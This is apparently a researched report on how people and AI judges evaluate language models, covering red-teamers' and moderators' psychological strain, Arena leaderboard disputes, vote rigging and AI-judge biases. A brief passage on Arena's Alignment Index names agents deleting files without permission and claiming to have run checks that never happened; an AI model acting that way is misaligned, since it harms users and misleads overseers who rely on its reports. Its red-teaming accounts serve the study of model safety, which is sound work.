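In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, 324 red-teamers (307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork) made 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. The 50 or so busiest workers averaged about 620 conversations each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Most conversations had one to four turns, and workers compared two replies at each turn, so someone in the busiest group would have read roughly 1,200 to 5,000 replies.

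Workers rated only about 35% of their attacks as successful, so many of the AI's replies were harmless. In a sample of 1,000 attacks, the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and nonviolent but unethical behavior such as lying. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism came up less often.

Before designing the task, the researchers interviewed people who had worked in trust and safety, the field that deals with harmful content at technology companies. They warned workers specifically about what they might read and explained the purpose of the work. Workers chose their own topics, and Anthropic encouraged them to stay within their own risk tolerance. It also suggested taking breaks, going for a walk, practicing mindfulness, limiting time on the task and alternating it with milder jobs.

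The interviewees also recommended paying workers for their time, because quotas add to the stress of harmful material. Anthropic paid its Upwork red-teamers $20 an hour. It paid the much larger Mechanical Turk group $7.50 to $9.50 for each completed set of five conversations, so those workers earned nothing during long breaks.

Anthropic gave more protection to a small group of Upwork workers who reviewed finished conversations. Three of them rated each of the 1,000 sampled attacks and labeled its topic. The researchers considered this work potentially riskier than red teaming because reviewers read harmful exchanges they had not written. Reviewers could see a short preview of each conversation and skip it. They earned at least $20 an hour. They also shared a Slack channel with one another and the researchers, who wanted them to have a supportive community.

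The researchers also asked reviewers to rate how the work made them feel, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). Average scores were 0.31 for upset, 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid, and 0.16 for hostile. They were higher for attentive (1.73), active (1.33) and alert (1.02). One reviewer called the tasks "so fun".

These results come from 49 optional responses by 15 people. An average of 0.31 totals 15 points, which could mean 15 responses reporting mild upset or about four near the top of the scale. The researchers sent the survey manually over Slack and received responses only sporadically. Anyone who disliked the work could ignore the survey or leave. Ganguli and colleagues report no measurements from before the work and no later follow-up, and their ethics review was informal and internal.

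The survey also left out the red-teamers, the people who carried out the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues say that red-teamers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions, but give no separate figures for them.

### The strain of playing the attacker

Red-teamers have to imagine harm as well as read about it. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe how a red-teamer may play a harasser or trafficker, plan what that person would try, and then judge the model's response. One red-teamer they quote proposed the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work."

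*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, warns that red-teamers may suffer moral injury, the distress people can feel after violating their own moral code. Those who cannot separate themselves from the roles they play may feel guilt or shame. The paper also attributes red-teamers' strain to repeatedly playing malicious people, anticipating harm and documenting it. It argues that organizations owe them better mental health support as a matter of workplace safety.

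Gillespie and colleagues wrote an essay rather than an empirical study, and they acknowledge that little research exists on red-teamers' wellbeing. Moral injury is a plausible risk, but nobody knows how common it is. A crowdworker who makes five short attacks presumably faces less risk than a professional, though Anthropic's busiest workers made hundreds of attacks.

### Distress before and after one session

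In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured people's feelings immediately before and after red teaming. Their 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who are commonly stereotyped as less able. Each spent about 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express that stereotype. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

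| Measure | Change after red teaming | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Increased | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Increased | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Increased | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Decreased | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | – |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes. If those changes followed a normal curve, an effect of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of participants became more distressed.

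The researchers recommended further support for five participants because of worrying reactions, including a pounding heart, shame and passive acceptance of the chatbot's insults. Some people took its replies as evidence of what others secretly think, and one said, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

Most participants still viewed the experience positively and wanted to take part again. Fourteen said the session was too short. They described pride in their skill, greater skepticism about AI and a sense that they were protecting other people from the same stereotype.

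Some workers felt relieved when an attack failed, but failed attacks could also be upsetting. One worker whose attacks all failed was ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make the chatbot call students like them inferior. With a safer model, workers read fewer harmful responses, but they still have to try to provoke them.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of insults aimed at participants' own group from the effects of harmful text in general or of a tiring task. The researchers took the second set of measurements before participants had a meditation break and did not follow up later, so the results are good evidence of immediate distress but don't show whether it lasted.

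Kim and colleagues also excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and researchers trained in counseling psychology watched for distress during the sessions. People without that screening and support might react more strongly. But Anthropic's workers, unlike Kim's participants, could avoid topics that affected them personally.

### Evidence from content moderation

Most clinical evidence on exposure to harmful material comes from content moderators, who review posts, images and videos for online platforms. Gillespie and colleagues cite cases among moderators of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's trauma. Kim and colleagues cite research in which moderators, especially those reviewing child sexual abuse material, had PTSD-like symptoms at levels similar to those of emergency responders.

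Monsumi Murmu, a moderator in Jharkhand, India, reviews about 800 images and videos a day, according to The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate*, which summarizes a report by The Guardian. She could not sleep for the first few months. The material disturbs her less now, but she says she feels "blank" and still sometimes has nightmares.

Another Indian worker, Raina Singh, started with text tasks such as flagging scams. After six months, without notice, she was reviewing child sexual abuse material. ZDNet Korea's *'아이들 지키는 신의 일?'...폭력·성적학대 콘텐츠 보는 인도 여성들*, another account of the Guardian report, says that a year after she quit, the thought of anything sexual still made her feel nauseated and detached from reality. In Kenya, annotators reportedly watched intimate videos recorded by Meta's smart glasses, according to Clubic's *IA : des travailleurs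 de l'ombre portent plainte pour violation des règles*.

These accounts mainly concern images and video, and moderators' rates of PTSD can't be applied directly to people who read chatbot replies. A video of an assault may show a real victim, while a chatbot's text is usually invented. Anthropic's red-teamers also chose their topics, whereas moderators have little control over what appears next. Moderators see far more material too. Murmu reviews more items in a day than the typical member of Anthropic's busiest group had conversations in the whole project.

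Kim and colleagues' participants became distressed in less than an hour with a text-based chatbot. Red-teamers also write the prompts that provoke harmful output, and this may make them feel guilt that content moderators don't. If the model produces images or video, the rater's work becomes much more like content moderation.

Gillespie and colleagues note that the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, DSM-5, includes repeated exposure to traumatic material at work among its criteria for PTSD. The criterion refers to details of traumatic events, so it is unclear whether fiction written by a chatbot would qualify. The evidence from content moderation gives developers good reason to limit repeated exposure, but they can't use it to predict how many red-teamers will become ill.

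### Legal claims

Contractors who train AI sued Scale AI, Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem in a federal court in California on 17 January 2025 (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*). They claimed psychological harm and alleged negligence and unsafe working conditions. The case, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, involves both text and images.

Contractors suing Scale AI say they reviewed and responded to material about suicide, bestiality and violence against women and children, often to help models give appropriate answers. According to Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content*, they allege that some workers developed PTSD, that they received no warning and that they never received the counseling they were promised. Scale disputes the lawsuit. It says that work on harmful content is critical to safe AI, and that it does not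 take projects that may include child sexual abuse material.

Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability* describes the case as still before the court and lists moral injury among the claimed harms. The complaint contains only allegations, and even a ruling for the workers might not show how much of the harm came from reading text.

Workers elsewhere may find it harder to bring such claims. ZDNet Korea reports that Indian labor law does not formally recognize psychological harm as a workplace injury. In Europe, the privacy group Noyb has filed five complaints against Scale AI, but these concern workers' personal data, according to The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*.

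### Skipping and filtering

Sparing workers the worst material can change which model appears safer. Suppose 10% of comparisons contain extreme material, and model A gives the more harmful reply in 90% of those and 48% of the rest. Model A gives the more harmful reply in about 52% of all comparisons, but it appears safer than the other model if the extreme ones are left out.

| Extreme comparisons that workers skip | How often workers pick A as more harmful |
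|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Half | 50% |
| All | 48% |

A model that is more harmful overall can look safer than another in a preference test if workers skip every extreme comparison. A preview that lets workers opt out can have this effect, and so can a filter that hides the worst replies.

A developer that filters out harmful replies before workers see them can partly correct for the missing comparisons by recording what the filter blocked. If the filter blocks only one of two replies, the developer can count that reply as more harmful without showing it to anyone. If it blocks both, the comparison stays undecided unless someone reads them. Counting blocked replies this way makes the ranking depend partly on the filter, so the developer should report how many comparisons the filter decided.

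Letting red-teamers choose their own topics creates a similar gap, because people are likely to avoid the ones they find most distressing. This may be one reason child abuse and self-harm were less common in Anthropic's sample. A smaller, specially supported team could cover such topics, but its results would reflect the change in attackers as well as in topics.

Blurring is better suited to images than to text, because blurred text is unreadable. Hiding only the offensive words could remove the difference between the two replies a rater is comparing. For images, Kim and colleagues cite research in which showing them in grayscale reduced moderators' burden without impairing their judgment, while heavy blurring made risks harder to assess.

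### Rotation, counseling and consent

Rotating workers reduces each person's exposure and spreads the choices over more people, which makes the results more reliable. If Anthropic had divided its attacks evenly among workers, each would have made about 120, compared with 620 for the busiest group. Rotation might also help if repeated exposure dulls people's sense of how harmful a reply is. Murmu's numbness suggests this could happen, though it doesn't show that exposure affects judgments of text.

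However, rotating workers exposes more people to harmful output, and some of them may react badly. It also makes it harder to build the close community that Anthropic's advisers recommended. Beginners replace experienced red-teamers, and Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were much more effective than others. Weaker attacks make it harder to tell which model is safer.

Counseling leaves the comparisons unchanged, but workers may not have access to it. Only two of eight Indian firms that The Guardian contacted offered it, according to ZDNet Korea. Where support exists, it may not be enough. Bianet's *Yapay zekâyı eğitmek için saatlerce istismar içerikleri izliyorlar* describes a December 2025 study of moderators in which considerable secondary trauma persisted despite workplace support.

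Workers may also avoid counseling because of stigma, strict performance targets or fear for their jobs. At the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, where more than 2,000 volunteers tried to provoke harmful replies from language models, nobody used the on-call therapists. Gillespie and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove nobody needed help. They consider support from colleagues, family and friends one of the most effective protections, but confidentiality agreements can stop workers from talking about what they have seen.

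Consent protects workers only if they know what they will see and can afford to stop. A contractor on Scale's Outlier platform was promised no nudity or gore but received pornographic audio to transcribe, according to Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers*. A source familiar with Scale's operations told reporters that contributors do not have to work with material they find uncomfortable.

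Kim and colleagues promised participants full payment even if they stopped early. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers for completing five conversations, so those who stopped partway could go unpaid. Paying people who withdraw makes their consent more meaningful, but it means accepting some incomplete work.

If the raters most disturbed by harmful replies withdraw, those who remain may judge the models more leniently. Losing raters from groups that a model insults could be especially damaging to the test. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did.

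They also suggest counting safe replies as successes, so that workers don't succeed only when a model insults them. This could give developers the examples of good refusals that Anthropic's early red-team data lacked. But it would also weaken workers' incentive to keep attacking, so developers would need to judge these results separately from the search for harmful replies.

### Automated red teaming

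Using a language model to write the attacks spares people that task. But people who judge the replies still have to read harmful conversations they did not write, which Anthropic considered potentially riskier than writing attacks. An AI could judge the replies instead, but its choices would have to match people's judgments of harm.

Automated attacks may also miss harms that depend on culture or context. Kim and colleagues cite research in which human red teams were better at finding these harms. A developer could use automated attacks for broad coverage and have people review a smaller set of conversations, but it would need to choose some of those conversations at random to find out what the automated system missed.

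Gillespie and colleagues warn that automation could make the remaining human work less visible and divert money from protecting the people who do it. If developers automate the easy cases and send people only the disturbing or disputed ones, total exposure could fall while each remaining worker's job gets worse.

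## Volunteer voters and AI judges as alternatives

Instead of hiring crowdworkers, a developer can compare models by collecting votes from volunteers or by having another language model choose between the models' replies. Volunteers work for free, and an AI judge can read harmful replies that might distress a person.

Chatbot Arena, the best-known source of volunteer votes, changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena. By January 2026 the site had more than 5 million monthly users and over 60 million conversations a month, according to LMArena (2026). The company makes money by selling evaluations to AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it also ranks.

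With so many votes, Arena can detect small differences. In mid-October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led the text ranking with a score of 1,525, plus or minus 9, from 4,892 votes, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The top ten models were within 31 points of one another, so the first should beat the tenth in only about 54% of decisive votes. The margins of error are about as wide as they would be if every vote were independent, so they probably do little to account for people who vote many times.

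Volunteers aren't paid, so they earn nothing by rushing or copying an AI's choice, but they also have little reason to check a reply carefully. In September 2025, Arena started removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026, it began counting votes from a new format in which an ordinary chat turns into a comparison between two models. It corrected for voters' tendency to favor the reply on the left and for the advantage models had when the same company's model had written the earlier replies.

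Nobody asks Arena's volunteers to provoke harmful replies, so most of them probably see fewer than a paid red-teamer does, and their votes contain little evidence about how models respond to determined attacks. Volunteers who do see a harmful reply have no employer to offer them counseling.

### Votes and refusals

Voters can favor a model that answers a request it should refuse. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, in which the win rate fell from 36% to 8% when a model refused on ethical grounds. The 36% is presumably below half because ties count as a win for neither model. Pasch did not adjust for other differences between the comparisons, so the refusals may not account for the whole drop.

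If they do, a model that refuses in 2% of its comparisons loses about half a percentage point from its overall win rate. That is roughly 4 Elo points, enough to drop a place or two near the top of the October ranking.

Kireyev studied whether users stop chatting after a refusal. The same chat model can, by chance, refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one, so Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. A refusal may hurt a model's chances more in a vote because the user can see another model's answer beside it.

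Users can also prefer a hallucinated (made-up) answer to an honest refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less with hallucinations, and least with refusals. Explaining an occasional refusal raised average satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91.

People judging whether a reply is ethical may also pay more attention to how the model responds than to how dangerous the request is. In a user study for *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its replies, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. Neither of these studies used Arena's voters, but both suggest that a blunt refusal would do badly on Arena even when refusing was right.

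Arena now measures some kinds of harmful behavior without relying on votes. In October 2026, it introduced an Alignment Index covering 27 models and 90,000 sessions in which models carried out tasks for users as agents. The index tracks failures that a user voting on the final result could easily miss, such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have run checks that never happened.

### The dispute over private testing

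Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose to publish only their best result. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

When a company tests many variants and picks the highest score, that score is likely to be too high by chance. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants and each gets 1,000 votes. The standard error of each score is about 11 Elo points, and the highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the company would gain about 17 points by chance.

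The researchers' simulation showed a gain of around 100 points from testing ten variants, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

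Arena's estimate is plausible. The calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each. Luck alone would produce a gain of 100 points only if each of the ten variants were scored on about 30 votes, and Arena collects at least 1,000.

But new votes correct only for luck. If the variants differ in tone or formatting, the company will pick the one that voters like most, and further votes will confirm its lead. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. It is a benefit only if the voters' favorite is also the best model for other purposes.

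The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on Arena's leaderboard was, in Arena's words, "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reports that the ordinary version did significantly worse. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive replies are to typical users on typical queries. This goes beyond the evidence, since voters also reward correct answers, but a company can clearly gain places by training a model to appeal to voters.

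The critics also objected to unequal access to data. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. When they experimentally increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

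The experiment shows that the data can help a model with the kinds of prompt people type on Arena's site. But Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment does not show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

Arena has since adopted some of the critics' recommendations. The right-hand column gives the rules that Arena published in April 2026:

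| Critics' recommendation, 2025 | Arena's rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private variant's score | Arena gives the results privately to the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as capacity allows |
| Sample models more fairly | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with more for some new and leading ones |
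| Remove open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| List all removed models | Arena keeps a public list |

The sampling rule is a real change. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, a model's chance of appearing rose with its score. Arena also now labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted after its release, which deals with the problem of luck. Arena still shares conversations from private tests with the developers, so a company that tests more variants can collect more data.

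### Rigged votes

A volunteer site is also open to people who want a particular model to win. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that an attacker could change the ranking with about a thousand votes if the site had no protection against bots. Arena worked with the researchers on defenses, including logins and tests to distinguish people from bots.

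*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) also studies attackers who choose each vote to promote one model. Its researchers warned Arena in September 2024. Both teams used simulations to avoid corrupting the real ranking, so their work shows that rigging is possible but doesn't show whether anyone has done it. A developer with its own paid workers is less vulnerable because it controls who takes part.

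### How an AI judge works

To use an AI judge, a developer gives a language model the conversation, two replies and a written standard, and asks which reply meets the standard better. The standard can include instructions for weighing helpfulness against harm, but the developer still has to choose the balance.

AI judges can favor whichever reply comes first, so developers often ask twice with the order swapped. If the judge picks the first reply both times, the comparison is a tie. If this happens in 30% of pairs and model A wins 60% of the rest, A's win rate is 57%, with each tie counted as half a win. Swapping removes the advantage of being first, but it shrinks the measured lead and doubles the cost.

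Swapping the order of the replies does not correct biases towards features of the replies themselves, because those features stay with a reply when it changes position. Judges can favor longer replies, text from their own model family and, as in the earlier experiment, heavy formatting.

An AI judge doesn't get tired or rush through tasks. But the same biases affect all its choices, so collecting more choices doesn't remove them.

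Using an AI judge also means fewer people have to read harmful replies, but content filters can stop the judge from labeling some of them. Kireyev used GPT-5.4 mini to label refusals, but OpenAI's content filter blocked some of the conversations, so Kireyev used WildGuard, a safety classification model, for those. The two models agreed on 89% of the replies that both labeled. They disagreed on the other 11%, even though deciding whether a reply is a refusal is fairly simple.

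### The price of a label

Kireyev paid about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations for refusal labels, or 0.03 cents each. A person earning $12 an hour and taking 30 seconds per label would cost 10 cents per label, more than 300 times as much.

Comparing two replies costs more than judging one because the judge has more to read. The estimates below use the October 2026 prices listed by IT之家 and assume 2,000 tokens of input and 300 of output, with the judge seeing the replies in both orders. For crowdworkers, they use the earlier estimate of 80 cents per comparison.

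| Judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per comparison | Cost of 4,900 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | – | 80 cents | $3,900 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 2.8 cents | $137 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $2 / $10 | 1.4 cents | $69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | 0.5 cents | $26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | $0.06 / $0.20 | 0.04 cents | $2 |

The cost of an AI judge depends heavily on how much it writes. If Claude Opus 5.5 produced 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each choice, a comparison would cost about 14 cents. The crowdworker's 80 cents also covers writing the conversation, which has to come from another source when an AI is the judge.

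### Where AI judges match people

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, tested AI judges on UPHELD, a collection of everyday conversations written by professional scriptwriters. The researchers work at Upwork, a marketplace for human work, so their employer has an interest in the result.

At each turn, language models wrote alternatives to the scriptwriter's next line. Five people then rated how closely each alternative matched the original in content and style, and judged whether it was a reasonable continuation. The researchers made this last question a yes or no because people in a pilot study had struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. Workers in preference tests often face the same difficulty when both replies are good.

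The raters' average kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The AI judge did better when the people agreed:

| Agreement among the five people | AI judge's accuracy, yes-or-no version | AI judge's accuracy, five-point version |
|---|---|---|
| Two gave the most common answer | 75.5% | 34% |
| Three or four did | 80% | 38% |
| All five did | 93% | 63% |

The judge was most accurate on items where all five people gave the same answer. On the hardest items, only two of the five gave the most common answer, so disagreeing with that answer is weak evidence that the judge was wrong.

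The yes-or-no figures need some caution. Five yes-or-no answers always produce a majority of at least three, so the first row must come from ratings with more than two options. It is unclear how Subasic and colleagues matched these ratings to the judge's yes-or-no answers. They also do not report a kappa for the judge, so some of its accuracy could be chance agreement.

The study's raters judged single replies against a human original, whereas workers in a preference test choose between two models' replies. Its results therefore can't be used to estimate accuracy in preference tests, but they do show that a judge's average accuracy depends on how many easy items the test contains.

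### Human labels as the yardstick

Developers usually decide whether to trust an AI judge by comparing its choices with people's, but people make mistakes. If crowdworkers pick the better reply 75% of the time, a perfect judge agrees with them only 75% of the time. A judge that also favors confident but wrong replies might agree with them 80% of the time, and a developer looking for the highest agreement would choose it over the perfect one.

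Tests of how models behave have the same problem. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) used AI to score 24 models on 904 scenarios covering qualities such as honesty and non-manipulation, and validated the scores against human judges. The paper acknowledges that both human and AI judgments of behavior can be unreliable or biased. Agreement with human judges can't show that the AI scorer would catch manipulation too subtle for those judges to notice.

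Some checks avoid this problem because the researchers know in advance which replies should score well. Subasic and colleagues included random replies and reworded versions of the scriptwriters' own lines. Their human raters correctly gave the random replies the lowest scores and the reworded lines the highest. A developer could test an AI judge in the same way, or put a factual error into one of two otherwise identical replies. These checks detect only the faults that researchers or developers thought to include.

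A developer that wants to know what people prefer can also use a small human sample to correct a large AI one. People judge n comparisons, the AI judges these and many more, and the developer adjusts the AI's overall result by how far it differed from people's choices on the shared comparisons. For two closely matched models, the best such correction makes the human sample worth about

n / (1 − ρ²), where ρ = 2a − 1

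and a is how often the AI and a person agree. With 90% agreement, 500 human choices are worth about 1,390. With 75% agreement they are worth only about 670.

Noise in individual human choices limits how many human comparisons an AI judge can replace. If crowdworkers are right about 75% of the time, as Anthropic's may have been, even a perfect judge could replace at most about a quarter of the comparisons. A developer who skips the correction for the judge's biases needs far fewer human comparisons, but has to trust that those biases don't favor one of its models.

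### When AI labels did better

AI labels don't always have the same faults as human ones. Constitutional AI replaces human red-teamers with a model. Anthropic said in 2023 that, surprisingly, people found models trained this way more harmless than models trained on human red teaming.

The result is informative because people judged the finished models, so it did not depend on whether AI labels matched the old human labels. The shortage of good refusals in Anthropic's red-team data plausibly explains it, and the raters' instructions to penalize evasive replies probably helped the new models too.

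So AI labels can be better training data than the human labels they replace. But Anthropic still needed people to establish this, and the comparison covered harmlessness, where its human data was especially poor. The result is weak evidence of whether an AI judge can predict which of two useful answers people would prefer.

Anthropic also used models to write multiple-choice tests for troubling behavior, which took minutes instead of the days or months people needed. BBQ, the social bias test that Anthropic had struggled to set up, took its developers about two person-years. Anthropic still relied on people to check the model-written questions, and warned that models could add their own social biases and invented facts.

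### What developers still ask people to do

In 2025 and 2026, developers still used people to judge what users want. OpenAI relied on contractors for Project Lily and on outside reviewers to check its work on safe completions. After the GPT-4o update, it promised to give expert testers more weight.

Automated evaluation is more common for questions about what a model did or might do. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for tendencies towards harmful action, and Anthropic said it was working to release an automated evaluation agent. In October 2026, Arena began using an AI judge instead of simple rules to decide whether an agent's computer commands had failed. The old rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures.

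Arena can test its judge without asking people what they prefer, because a person can check whether a command failed by reading the session's log. No comparable record shows whether a reply was tactful or whether an explanation was clear to the person who needed it.
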